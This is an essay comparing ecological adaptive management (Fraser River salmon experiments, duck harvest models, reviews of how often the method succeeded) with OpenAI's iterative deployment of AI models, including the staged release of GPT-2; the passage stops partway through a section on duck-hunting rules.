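# Iterative deployment of AI and the record of adaptive management

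## The two methods of learning by doing

Adaptive management is a way of running a natural system, such as a fishery, river or wetland, so that each action also tests rival ideas about how the system works, and the results guide later actions. Ecologists developed it in the 1970s. Iterative deployment is a policy under which an artificial intelligence developer releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses what it observes of them in use to make later ones safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a leading advocate. People who favour either method accept that nobody can predict everything a complicated system will do, so some of the knowledge has to come from acting and watching.

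Resource managers have practiced adaptive management for close to fifty years and have written at length about where it went wrong. OpenAI began iterative deployment in 2019. Few writers have compared the two methods in detail, so most parallels between them are inferences from the structure of the two problems.

### Adaptive management

A group around the ecologist C. S. Holling developed the method at the University of British Columbia and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. They criticized the environmental impact assessment, in which reviewers judge the plan for a dam or a pipeline after its designers have finished it. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, Holling (1978) objected that by then the basic features of a project are hard to change, and that reviewers who do not know what will matter tend to measure everything. His list of twelve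 "myths" of the field included the beliefs that an assessment should cover every possible impact and that it should aim to eliminate uncertainty. He thought trial and error had served humanity well, but only where someone is left to learn from a failure, the damage is reversible, and the experimenter is willing to start again. These conditions were becoming harder to meet in large modern projects.

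Much of the mathematics came from fisheries research. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, had already worked on how a manager should vary the harvest to learn about the stock. In *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management*, Walters and Hilborn (1978) wrote that "we bury our mistakes instead of learning from them." In the usual practice they described, scientists fit one model, managers set the harvest somewhat below what it recommends to be safe, and people seldom treat a failure as a test of the model.

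The fullest early statement is *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, by Holling's colleague Carl Walters (1986). Walters argued that basic research could not fill the gap because some of the most important processes, such as the spread of disease among crowded spawning fish, appear only at the scale of a whole river or region. Management is often the only activity that works at that scale, so he concluded that it should routinely include deliberately experimental policies.

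Williams and Brown (2013), two scientists at the US Geological Survey, describe the cycle in *Adaptive Management*. It has a planning part and a repeating part. In the planning part, managers and the people their decisions affect first agree on objectives, such as a steady catch or a certain number of nesting birds, so that they can tell a good result from a bad one. They list the possible actions, then write down a model of the system, or several where they disagree, to predict what each action will do. They also decide what to measure and how.

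The repeating part starts only after the planning part. The managers choose an action based on their current beliefs. They then monitor it, which means taking planned, repeated measurements of what happens after the action. They compare the measurements with each model's predictions, become more confident in the model that predicted better, and use their revised beliefs to choose the next action. They close the loop when they change an action because of what monitoring found. A decision rule, an agreement in advance on which result will lead to which change of action, makes that step harder to put off. The managers also reopen the planning part from time to time, because objectives shift and new options appear.

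According to Williams and Brown, many people mistakenly believe that they practise adaptive management, most often because their project includes some monitoring. An adaptive project also needs a prediction and someone ready to act on the results.

### One fishery, three ways of learning

Managers of the sockeye salmon on the Fraser River in British Columbia decide how many adults to let past the nets to spawn. The offspring return four years later. In the records from 1939 to 1973, returns rose roughly in proportion to the number of spawners. This increase must stop at some point, but the data do not show where, and Walters drew two curves through the same points. Returns level off as the river fills on one curve, while on the other they peak and then fall because of crowding.

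In an exercise for students he gives equations for both. With S for spawners and R for returning fish, in millions, the levelling curve is R = S / (0.1237 + 0.1025 S) and the peaked curve is R = S × exp(1.96 − 0.44 S). Random variation of about 30 per cent from one year to the next blurs both. The equations yield these average returns:

| Spawners (millions) | Return if the curve levels off (millions) | Return if the curve peaks (millions) |
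|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish three ways of managing such a stock. Under trial and error, the manager makes early choices more or less haphazardly, then chooses from those that gave better catches. Without a model, the manager changes the quota after a bad year with little idea of why the year was bad.

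Passive adaptive management means following the policy that looks best now and updating beliefs from whatever happens. The manager fits one curve and acts as though it were correct. If that is the peaked curve, the manager lets about 1.6 million fish spawn to get the largest lasting catch, and at that number both curves predict a return of about 5.6 million. The fish come back as expected year after year, and the manager grows more confident without learning which curve is right. Walters and Holling object that under passive policies, the right and wrong models may predict the same response for as long as people manage by the wrong one. They also object that passive policies tend to mix up the effects of fishing with those of the weather and the ocean. Even where managers had records of fifty years or more, scientists were still arguing about which of the two had driven a decline.

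Active adaptive management means choosing actions partly to learn from their results, as in a planned experiment. The manager treats both curves as possible and lets, say, three million fish spawn each year for several years. After each return, the manager uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability p of one curve to pL / (pL + (1 − p)L′), where L and L′ are the likelihoods of the observed return under that curve and the other. At three million spawners the curves' predictions differ by about a fifth, and a rough calculation suggests that about nine annual returns would usually be enough to tell which curve is right. At 1.6 million spawners, no realistic number of years would be enough.

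The test reduces this year's catch because it leaves more fish to spawn. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the value of information, the expected gain from deciding with a piece of knowledge rather than without it. In the students' example that value is low, so a passive policy is good enough. If returns level off, the best policy would raise the yearly catch only from about 4.0 to 4.1 million fish, whereas holding three million spawners on a river where returns peak would reduce the catch by about 1.3 million fish a year. Testing looked more promising on the real Fraser. Walters and Holling cite analyses in which the gain to the fishing industry from a larger spawning stock might be worth as much as half a billion dollars.

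They also illustrate the choice with round numbers. Keeping the present policy is worth 1.0 whichever hypothesis is true. The experiment is worth 0.5 if the present stock is already the best one and 2.0 if a larger stock would be better. The experiment therefore has the higher expected value unless the probability that the present stock is best exceeds two thirds. At even odds, it is worth 1.25. A manager who knew the truth beforehand could expect 1.5, so the information is worth 0.25, a quarter of the fishery's value under the present policy.

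In a short summary of the book, Walters reported that the calculations favored either no deliberate change or a big one. He said small changes, which he called "tinkering", have practically no value for settling major uncertainties because natural variation hides their effects, yet they still annoy or even hurt the people who fish.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's version began with GPT-2, a language model that writes text by predicting the next word. In February 2019, OpenAI described the model in *Better language models and their implications* but declined to release it in full, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and OpenAI released only a version about 8 per cent of that size. The company called the decision an experiment and promised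 to discuss it again in six months.

In May 2019 OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a staged release, as MIT Technology Review recounted. It meant publishing a family of models one at a time, from smaller to larger, with time after each stage to study the effects. The term now usually means giving wider and wider groups access to one model, such as staff, then testers, then the public. OpenAI released a version with roughly 350 million parameters that May and gave the two larger ones to outside research partners. A version with roughly 770 million followed in August. At that point OpenAI planned to publish the full model within months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change the plan. It released the full model on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported.

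OpenAI's decision to release the full model did draw on what it had learned along the way. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. The small difference between the top two sizes made OpenAI more inclined to publish. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company judged too little to rely on alone. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The process was a better learning loop than many that are described as one, because it had outside measurement and a stated plan, but it lacked thresholds. The May update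 lists what OpenAI weighed, including how easy each size was to use and how likely others were to build the same thing, but it gives no level of any of these that would have halted the release.

By 2025 the practice had become a doctrine. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, will arrive. In the discontinuous view, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, and the only way to prepare is to treat today's weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI wrote that it had done with GPT-2. In the continuous view, which OpenAI now holds, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

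The company does this in addition to running pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's abilities or behaviour before anyone uses it. If a model poses unacceptable risks, the company expects to release it only to trusted users, or to release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. A company can also limit a model to internal deployment, meaning use within the company that built it, either before public release or instead of it.

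Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 announcement, objected to the company's account of this history. Nolan (2025) reported his objections in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage held that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of the caution rested on a belief in a sudden jump to AGI. He worried that the retelling was meant to set up a burden of proof under which a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it acts, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

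The documents of 2019 mostly support his account. The February announcement discusses fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing, and makes no argument about a jump to AGI. His account slightly simplifies the timing, since the plan for gradual release appeared only in May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since moved closer to his view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the nervousness about GPT-2 a "misplaced worry", but he also credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment, which makes the episode the start of the doctrine rather than its opposite.

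GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous, and the full model has been public since November 2019. That does not make it unreasonable to have waited nine months to find out. The absence of visible misuse after a slow release also does not show what a fast release would have done, because nobody compared the two. The dispute matters for learning from deployment because a company that misremembers why it ran a trial will draw the wrong lesson from the result.

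### Three claims for releasing in steps

OpenAI's statements combine the claims that use reveals failures that tests miss, that society gets time to adapt, and that lessons from one model carry over to the next. Any of these could be true without the others. Neither the 2025 statement nor Altman's mentions adaptive management, so we can only infer what ecology can contribute to each.

Adaptive management was also founded on the claim that use reveals what tests miss. Walters argued that no study of a few salmon in a small area can guarantee to show what will happen in a crowded river. The ecological record therefore bears directly on this claim, and even more on whether people act on the surprises they see. AI developers have advantages here. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replay a failure on an identical copy and test a repair the same day, while no fisheries manager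 can run a salmon season twice. Critics of iterative deployment mostly do not deny that developers learn from it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, objects to the risk to the public. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them.

Altman writes that society needs time to contend with each level of AI capability in turn, and to understand and integrate it. This claim about adaptation could be true even if OpenAI learned nothing from its releases, because it concerns the pace of change and what everyone else does meanwhile. Ecology has little to offer on it, because fish do not prepare for changes in policy. The nearest counterpart is the fishing industry. Walters wanted limits on licences, money for retraining and insurance against bad years, so that fishing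 communities could absorb a change of policy. Experience with such schemes might show how flexible an industry can become, but it would reveal little about whether a whole society uses a warning well.

The doctrine is most vulnerable on whether lessons carry over, and OpenAI hedges on this point, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a great deal from earlier ones. Together with Walters's finding about tinkering, this suggests a dilemma. Small changes keep old lessons valid but teach little, while the large changes that teach a lot may produce a system those lessons no longer fit. The dilemma is probably less severe for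 AI. Small changes teach little in a fishery because natural variation hides their effects, but a developer can give two models the same test thousands of times until even a slight difference shows.

Ecology also offers evidence that lessons can become outdated. Walters recalls that in 1978 the fisheries scientist W. E. Ricker lamented that managers of Pacific salmon used less information than their predecessors had twenty years before. The managers agreed, but answered that conditions had changed so much that the old data no longer applied, even though they were still managing Pacific salmon. A developer that replaces one model with a more capable one changes the very system it is managing, so it needs new evidence that a given safeguard still works, rather than evidence from the last release.

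### Adaptive governance for AI

Some scholars have applied ideas from environmental policy to AI, though more to governments than to developers. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, take the term adaptive governance from environmental governance. It refers to rules and institutions that change as the people running them learn. This is broader than adaptive management, in which managers test particular actions on a particular system. Reuel and Undheim contrast adaptive governance with laws that legislators write once and leave unchanged for five or ten years. They propose expert committees inside government, scheduled revisions of AI rules, and pilot programmes. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, reach a similar conclusion from complexity theory. They argue that AI systems resemble other complex systems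 in which small causes can have large and sudden effects, so policymakers should draw on the principles of adaptive management developed in climate policy and environmental governance.

Neither paper evaluates how those principles worked in practice. Reuel and Undheim state that others have successfully implemented adaptive governance in public health during COVID-19 and in sustainability policy. They cite studies for this but don't describe a case or give a success rate. They also discuss four dangers: weak oversight, shallow analysis, uncertainty for businesses, and capture of the regulator by industry. These worries are sensible, but Reuel and Undheim base them on the nature of AI and regulation, not on what happened to fisheries or rivers. Kolt and colleagues recommend the principles in a few sentences, then discuss how four existing AI frameworks provide for their own revision. They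 note that none specifies what information would prompt a revision, and they think this may be an advantage because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. An adaptive manager would be more concerned about this omission because it leaves the frameworks without a decision rule.

Evidence on how adaptive management had performed was already available. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, had judged the method more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems, and Williams and Brown found "relatively few success stories" after forty years of its practice. This record does not refute either paper's recommendation, since a method can fail in rivers for reasons that do not apply to software, but the recommendation needs an argument about what those reasons were.

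### The parts of the loop

Such an argument has to examine each part of the learning loop separately, because the loop can fail in several places and each failure looks different. Lee points out that an explicit model of the system provides the baseline for defining surprise, so people who monitor without first making predictions may collect data for years and never find themselves wrong. If every action resembles the last, even good predictions and measurements cannot show which of the rival ideas is right, as on the Fraser River at 1.6 million spawners. A clear result changes nothing if nobody has agreed how to respond to it, or if those who would lose from the change can block it. The loop also depends on there being another round of action.

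Both methods need the same six things. The salmon column below lists what an active test would require, and the other column lists what OpenAI had in 2019.

| Part of the loop | An active test on the salmon river | The release of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Each curve gives the return to expect from a given number of spawners | A list of feared misuses, without numbers |
| Planned variation | Far more spawners than usual, for several years | Four sizes of model, smallest first |
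| Monitoring | A yearly count of returning fish | Partners' studies and OpenAI's own watch for misuse |
| Decision rule | The returns at which managers will switch to the other curve | A warning that findings or misuse could change the plan |
| Institutions | A regulator able to keep the test going when fishers protest | OpenAI, with research partners but no outside authority over the decision |
| Chance to repeat and undo | A new return each year, and the option of going back to the old quota | A new stage every few months, but no way to recall a published model |

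## How often adaptive management has worked

Most attempts at adaptive management have ended before anyone ran an experiment. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had joined over twenty years. Seven led to a fairly large management experiment, and only two of those had a sound statistical design, with adequate controls and replication. In two more exercises, the planners could not find an experiment that seemed practical. The other sixteen disappeared without a visible product or got stuck in building and refining models.

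Walters thought that modelling had often become a substitute for action. After seven of the exercises, agencies kept investing heavily in background data and detailed simulations but ran no field experiments. At one workshop, an agency representative called the planners' simple models "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters doubted that the bigger models would predict any better. A fish population model multiplies the number of eggs by a series of survival rates, so doubling the estimate for any one stage doubles the predicted number of young fish, however good the other estimates are. More detailed models include more of these rates, each of which could be wrong.

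By 2007 there were about 100 cases to consider, from the recovery of endangered desert fish to the protection of the Great Barrier Reef. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, classed most of them as failures because managers never carried out an experimental programme. Even the handful that got that far had serious problems with monitoring. He traced most of the failures to three institutional causes:

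- Agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that a large experiment needs.
- Decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty and take it into account when they chose a policy.
- Too few people were willing to lead, which meant doing the hard work of planning and running a complicated new programme.

He gave another estimate in a comment for Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, an article about a study of German anglers. Perhaps 10 of 50 attempts over forty years had led to some change of policy, and managers had taken the experimental results seriously and acted on them in only a few.

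These tallies probably overlap, and the last one may cover only attempts by Walters and his circle. Their advantage is that he knew of plans that collapsed without leaving a publication, which a journal search would miss. But agencies may have called him in for their hardest problems. His standard was also strict, because he and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia use "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms. A programme that learned without a deliberate experiment would still count as a failure.

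### Counts from the published literature

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) tried to count more systematically in *Adaptive management of biological systems*. In October 2011 they searched a database of scientific articles and found 1,336 that mentioned adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation. They read the 316 that emphasized it most. Only 61 of these claimed to put it into practice, and together those 61 described 54 separate projects.

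Of the 54 projects, 27 had published quantitative results. Thirteen had a conceptual model, an explicit account of how the system works, against which managers could compare the results of their actions. In their abstract, Westgate and colleagues describe these 13 as the projects with published monitoring data, but the detailed results support the narrower description based on conceptual models, because 27 projects had published some data.

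Westgate and colleagues then checked the 13 projects against six steps of the adaptive cycle, from agreeing on goals to adjusting the action after monitoring. Only four completed all six: the rules for duck hunting in the United States, the return of the hihi, a rare bird, to a New Zealand island, the restoration of sand-mined land in Australia, and the monitoring of environmental schemes on British farms.

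Many other projects may have stalled early. Westgate and colleagues found 58 articles about projects in their initial stages, almost as many as the 61 about projects under way or complete. But the early-stage articles were less than five years old on average, so some of those projects may have just needed more time.

McFadden, Hiller and Tyre (2011), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Adaptive Management Approaches*, sorted 96 articles published in eight leading journals between 2000 and 2009 by how far each had taken adaptive management. Thirteen articles, or 14 per cent, reached the top category, which generally required managers to act, monitor the outcome and use the results in their next decision. The largest group, 40 articles, only suggested that adaptive management would suit some problem.

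McFadden and colleagues also compared two schools of adaptive management. The resilience-experimentalist school involves stakeholders throughout, builds detailed models of the whole ecosystem and emphasizes experiments. The decision-theoretic school settles the objectives and options first, then builds a simpler model to help choose between them. Seven of the 23 decision-theoretic articles reached the top category, against 5 of the 46 resilience-experimentalist ones. This fits Walters's complaint about endless modelling, but the numbers are small. If the schools were equally effective, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

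The most favourable figure comes from *Adaptive management: where are we now?* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2013), which reviewed 187 papers from 2009. More than half recommended adaptive management, usually in passing, but only 15 reported applying it. The researchers who applied it claimed success in nine of these papers, admitted failure in one and gave no verdict in five.

Papers on nine of the 15 applications (60 per cent) reported success, but the standard was loose. Only three reported progress towards the managers' objectives, and one of those was a modelling study with no field project. In the other six, the success was informative monitoring or assessment. On average, the 15 applications included fewer than five of the eight components that Rist and colleagues took from the work of adaptive management's founders. Thirteen included some reflection on results, but only eight included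 a completed or planned repeat of the cycle.

| Source | Cases | Test | Cases that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters (1997) | 25 planning exercises | A large experiment took place | 7 (28%) |
| Walters (1997) | 25 planning exercises | The experiment was also well designed | 2 (8%) |
| Walters (2007) | About 100 attempts | An experimental programme took place | A handful |
| Westgate and colleagues | 54 projects | Published quantitative results | 27 (50%) |
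| Westgate and colleagues | 54 projects | A conceptual model to compare results with | 13 (24%) |
| McFadden and colleagues | 96 articles | Managers used results in the next decision | 13 (14%) |
| Rist and colleagues | 15 reported applications | The researchers claimed success | 9 (60%) |

### Why the figures differ

The range is wide mainly because the studies judged success differently. Walters asked whether an experiment started, McFadden and colleagues asked whether anyone used the results, and Rist and colleagues recorded whether researchers considered their own project a success. A manager thinking of proposing the method to an agency should count plans that never started as failures, because the new proposal could easily never start either. But those plans are almost no help in judging whether the method works once people carry it out.

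Writers who quote the counts sometimes misread the denominator. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* cites Westgate and colleagues for the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of 1,336 adaptive management studies included monitoring data. The arithmetic is right, but it divides 13 projects by 1,336 articles, most of which were not presented as accounts of a project. The 13 make up 24 per cent of the 54 projects. The low share of articles mostly shows that ecologists write about the method far more often than they try it.

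Researchers also disagree about what counts as adaptive management. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) describes it as "widely applied in fisheries", where scientists combine monitoring with models to estimate the largest sustainable catch, then update the estimate from landings and surveys. Westgate and colleagues found no fisheries project that claimed to practise it. They suspected that their search had missed some examples in technical reports, but much of the disagreement is about the label. In 1978, Walters and Hilborn criticized something close to this routine of fitting a model and setting a catch, so the same yearly stock assessment can count as a success of adaptive management or as the problem it was meant to solve.

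Rist and colleagues would require formal learning: managers must state what they expect, compare it with what happens and revise their models or actions accordingly. They argue that much of what people call passive adaptive management is ordinary good practice under a new name. The American duck programme appears in almost every list of successes, but Rist and colleagues point out that it learns from competing models and yearly monitoring without experimenting as such. A definition that required deliberate experiments would therefore exclude the field's best-known success. If any feedback were enough, most competent managers would already be practising adaptive management, and the counts would be far too low. Rist and colleagues' definition seems the most useful of these because it includes the duck programme but still excludes managers who only react to bad years.

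### Cases the searches missed

Searches of journals also miss programmes that should be counted. Williams and Brown describe four working examples, but only the duck programme is among the 13 that Westgate and colleagues examined. The other three concern flows on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, visitors and golden eagles in Denali National Park, and the harvest of horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, which also affects shorebirds called red knots.

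A larger omission from the main reviews is a programme that began in South Africa's Kruger National Park in the 1990s, became the standard for planning in all the country's national parks, and spread to Australia. It has run for more than 25 years. Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025) trace its history in *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*. They searched two databases for the programme's exact name and found 38 relevant publications. They added 36 more, mostly from their own knowledge of the field, so even such a specific search would have missed about half the literature.

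The Kruger case weakens the claim that working programmes hardly exist, but it is weaker evidence on whether they do better than other management. Roux and colleagues work in the programme, and they mainly credit it with clearer goals, more trust and a shift from reacting to crises towards planning ahead. A park could make these gains without resolving any uncertainty about its ecosystem.

Missing cases may bias the counts in either direction. McFadden and colleagues suggest that managers may have little interest in publishing a success and editors may not think it worth printing. Abandoned plans are at least as easy to miss, since they leave no results to report. Walters's tallies include such plans, but the searches mostly do not, so the share of all plans that lead to a result someone uses could well be lower than the share among published projects.

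Other recent work has not changed the general picture much. In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine still judge that conservation agencies rarely realize the method's potential. *Adaptive Management of Flows in a Regulated River*, a report on the 26-year Bridge River experiment, also notes that few experimental programmes have been completed and reported. In *Adaptive management for recreational fisheries decisions in the face of uncertainty*, Robinson, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2026) describe good examples from the Great Barrier Reef, Germany and British Columbia. They chose these cases to illustrate best practice, so the chapter cannot show how common it is.

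### Compared with what?

We can't tell from any of the counts what ordinary management would have achieved. None of the 15 applications that Rist and colleagues examined included a comparison with an alternative, and they knew of no study that had compared the costs of adaptive and conventional management in the same system. A fish stock that recovers under an adaptive programme might have recovered anyway after a few years of good ocean conditions, and a disappointing programme might still have done better than the policy it replaced. Walters warned in 1997 against assuming that a sound baseline policy is available.

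Failure to monitor is also common in conservation projects that don't use adaptive management. According to *Grasping at water*, a 2025 review of freshwater conservation, funders rarely support monitoring after a project, and only a small fraction of monitored projects have a suitable control. The failure is harder to excuse in adaptive management, whose purpose is to learn from results, but abandoning the method would not by itself produce better evidence.

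Rist and colleagues argue that most of the familiar barriers, such as cost, rigid institutions and quarrelling stakeholders, obstruct any kind of management. They add that neither cost nor stakeholders had been an obstacle in the applications they reviewed. This is weak evidence, because a project that ran out of money at the planning stage would not have produced an application to review. Their broader point is partly right, since agencies of every kind lack money and leaders. But these shortages will hamper adaptive management more than other methods, because it requires officials to admit uncertainty and pay for extra monitoring.

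For *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers on wildlife. They recorded every obstacle mentioned and separated those with empirical support from those merely repeated from earlier work. Of the supported obstacles, 73 per cent concerned the management process, such as vague objectives, too little money and staff who did not understand the method. Laws and institutional structures accounted for 14 per cent, and the ecosystem accounted for 13 per cent.

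The figures count mentions of obstacles, and a fatal obstacle counts the same as a minor one, so they don't show that the process causes about three quarters of failures. The result also depends on the categories. Månsson and colleagues assigned 11 of their 16 types of obstacle, or 69 per cent, to the process, so that category would have come out far ahead even if every type had been equally common. The result doesn't contradict Walters's emphasis on institutions, because Månsson and colleagues include resources, leadership and organizational culture under process, and all three of his causes would fall in that category.

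Their discussion of geese shows why a small category can still matter. The barnacle goose was once threatened in Europe and is now superabundant, but because the law still protects it, managers cannot set a goal of reducing its numbers. However well they monitor the population, they may be unable to act on what they find.

### What the anglers learned

Some researchers have responded to the discouraging counts by measuring what participants learn. Fujitani, McFall and colleagues (2017), in *Participatory adaptive management leads to environmental learning outcomes*, worked with German angling clubs that manage their own lakes and often stock them with extra fish. In experiments lasting several years, anglers and scientists varied the density of two fish species in 24 lakes. The researchers compared anglers who took part in the programme with others who only heard a lecture, and with a placebo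 group.

After eight months, the participants remembered more ecology than the lecture group. They were also the only group whose personal norms and beliefs about stocking changed, and the only one that reported less intention to stock fish in future. This is stronger evidence than any of the counts because the placebo group shows what would have happened without the programme. However, the study does not isolate the effect of participation. According to a press release from IGB (2017), the freshwater research institute in Berlin, the participants had also attended the four-and-a-half-hour seminar on stocking theory, so they spent more time on the subject than the lecture group. The study also measured what people knew and intended rather than what happened to the fish.

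In later related work, Radinger, Matern and colleagues (2023, summarized by IGB) ran whole-lake experiments with angling clubs in 20 German lakes and found that improving the habitat did more for fish populations than stocking. In northern Europe, *Population control by means of organised hunting effort* reports that local hunters helped plan and evaluate a scheme for managing pink-footed geese. Månsson and colleagues report that the goose population is approaching its target.

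Walters called the angling study a "very interesting success story" and wrote that all of the few successes he knew of had strong stakeholder involvement, though he did not think involvement was enough. California's Marine Life Protection Act required an adaptive approach to marine reserves, and many stakeholders helped choose where the reserves would go, but there was little interest in the monitoring needed to find out which reserves, if any, were doing good. His comparison would be more informative if we knew how many of the 40 or so unsuccessful attempts had also involved stakeholders closely, because if most had, involvement would be a poor predictor of success.

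### Counting AI releases

OpenAI and Altman argue for iterative deployment from general reasoning and examples such as GPT-2. Counting how often it has worked would test the argument better, and in one respect would be easier than the counts in ecology. Public releases have names and dates, and a small number of companies build the leading models, so a researcher could list the releases directly instead of searching for articles that use the right phrase. The list would still miss models that a company delayed, cancelled or kept for internal deployment. Safety findings may have made the most difference in those cases, so leaving them out could make developers look worse at learning than they are.

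The researcher would also need to avoid counting every release as an attempt to learn. In the failures Walters recorded, the fishing or water management usually continued without the experiment. Releasing a new AI model is like opening another fishing season. Companies release models to earn money and attract users whether or not they learn anything about safety, so frequent releases do not show that developers have overcome the obstacle that stopped most ecological programmes.

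Whether the release of GPT-2 counts as a success depends heavily on the test. It would succeed by the loose standard of the papers Rist and colleagues reviewed, because the monitoring was informative. It would probably also pass the test McFadden and colleagues used, because OpenAI considered its partners' findings when it decided to publish the full model. It would fail Walters's test for a well-designed experiment, because it had no control.

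A useful record would begin before the release, with what the developer expected and which results would make it change course. It would then list who monitored the model, what they found, what the developer changed and how quickly. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes something similar for public policy on AI. Governments would collect data continuously, check outcomes against predictions using explicit criteria for updating beliefs, and set dates for automatic review. The proposal concerns future policies, but a researcher could apply the same checks to past releases.

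*Decisions at the end of the world* (2026) uses official documents to track one part of adaptive management, whether governments ever returned to decisions they had made under the Antarctic Treaty. The rules require a review of management plans for protected sites to begin at least every five years. Of 84 measures adopting such plans between 1995 and 2012, governments left only 8 untouched for twelve years. Two other types of decision have no review date, and about 66 per cent of one type and about 79 per cent of the other had no recorded follow-up.

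Review dates probably help, although site plans may also need updating more often than other decisions do. But officials can renew a plan because its review date has arrived and change nothing of substance, so a revision doesn't prove that they learned anything. Counting AI releases would be an even worse measure of learning, because developers frequently replace their models for commercial reasons. Researchers would need a record of the reason and evidence for each change to tell whether monitoring prompted a new safeguard or the safeguard merely arrived with the next model.

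## Predictions stated before acting

Managers who write down a prediction before acting can find out that they were wrong, but one prediction is seldom enough. Other ideas may have predicted the same result, and if the prediction fails, the managers are left without an alternative. If they write down predictions from two or more competing ideas, the result can support one idea over another.

Johnson and Pine add that the rival ideas should lead to different decisions. If two theories about why fish are scarce lead to the same quota, a manager gains little by testing them.

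### Four models of the mallard

The United States has used competing predictions to set duck-hunting rules since 1995, in a programme called adaptive harvest management. It began with the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent, because hunters shoot a lot of mallards and they have usually been a good guide to the state of other ducks. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's report for the 2025 season, *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), explains the two disagreements behind the original models.

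Biologists disagreed about whether hunting reduces the number of ducks alive the next spring. If hunting deaths are additive, they come on top of deaths from cold, hunger and predators. If they are compensatory, the ducks that survive hunting are more likely to survive the winter, so moderate hunting makes little difference by spring. Biologists also disagreed about whether reproduction falls weakly or strongly as the population grows. Combining the two possible answers to each question gives four models. The model with additive deaths and a weak fall in reproduction leads to the strictest hunting rules, because such a population is slow to replace the ducks it loses.

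The Service gave each model a weight, the probability that it was the best of the four. After each spring count, it multiplied each model's weight by the model's likelihood, the probability of that count if the model were correct. It then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This extends Bayes' rule from the two salmon curves to four models. The new weight of model 1 is w₁L₁ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄), where w is an old weight and L is a likelihood.

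Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were about nine million mallards last spring and the models start with equal weights. Their predictions typically miss by about 0.8 million because of weather and counting errors. This spring's count is 8.0 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, each model's likelihood is proportional to exp(−d² / (2 × 0.8²)), where d is the difference, in millions, between its prediction and the count.

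| Hunting deaths | Effect of crowding on reproduction | Weight before | Predicted mallards (millions) | Relative likelihood | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | Weak | 25% | 9.2 | 0.32 | 11% |
| Compensatory | Strong | 25% | 8.4 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Additive | Weak | 25% | 8.6 | 0.75 | 26% |
| Additive | Strong | 25% | 7.8 | 0.97 | 33% |

For the first model, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.32 divided by 0.73, the sum of the four products. The combined weight on additive deaths rises from 50 to 59 per cent. If each model's prediction were off by the same amount three years in a row, the first model's weight would fall below 2 per cent. The combined weight on additive deaths would still be only 65 per cent, because the second model would keep a third of the weight by being roughly right about reproduction.

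Each year's final weights become the next year's starting weights. Johnson and Pine think this makes Bayes' rule the natural statistical method for adaptive management, since evidence too weak to be conclusive in one year can accumulate over many. Managers can also act before one model is clearly the best, by choosing the rules that do best on average across the models, with each model counted in proportion to its weight.

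### From a spring count to a hunting season

The Service chooses among four sets of rules, called closed, restrictive, moderate and liberal. CustomsMobile's *Duck season regulatory alternatives* (2026) reproduces the federal regulation, which gives the details for each flyway, or migration route. In the Mississippi Flyway, hunters may shoot three ducks a day for 30 days under the restrictive option, six a day for 45 days under the moderate one and six a day for 60 days under the liberal one.

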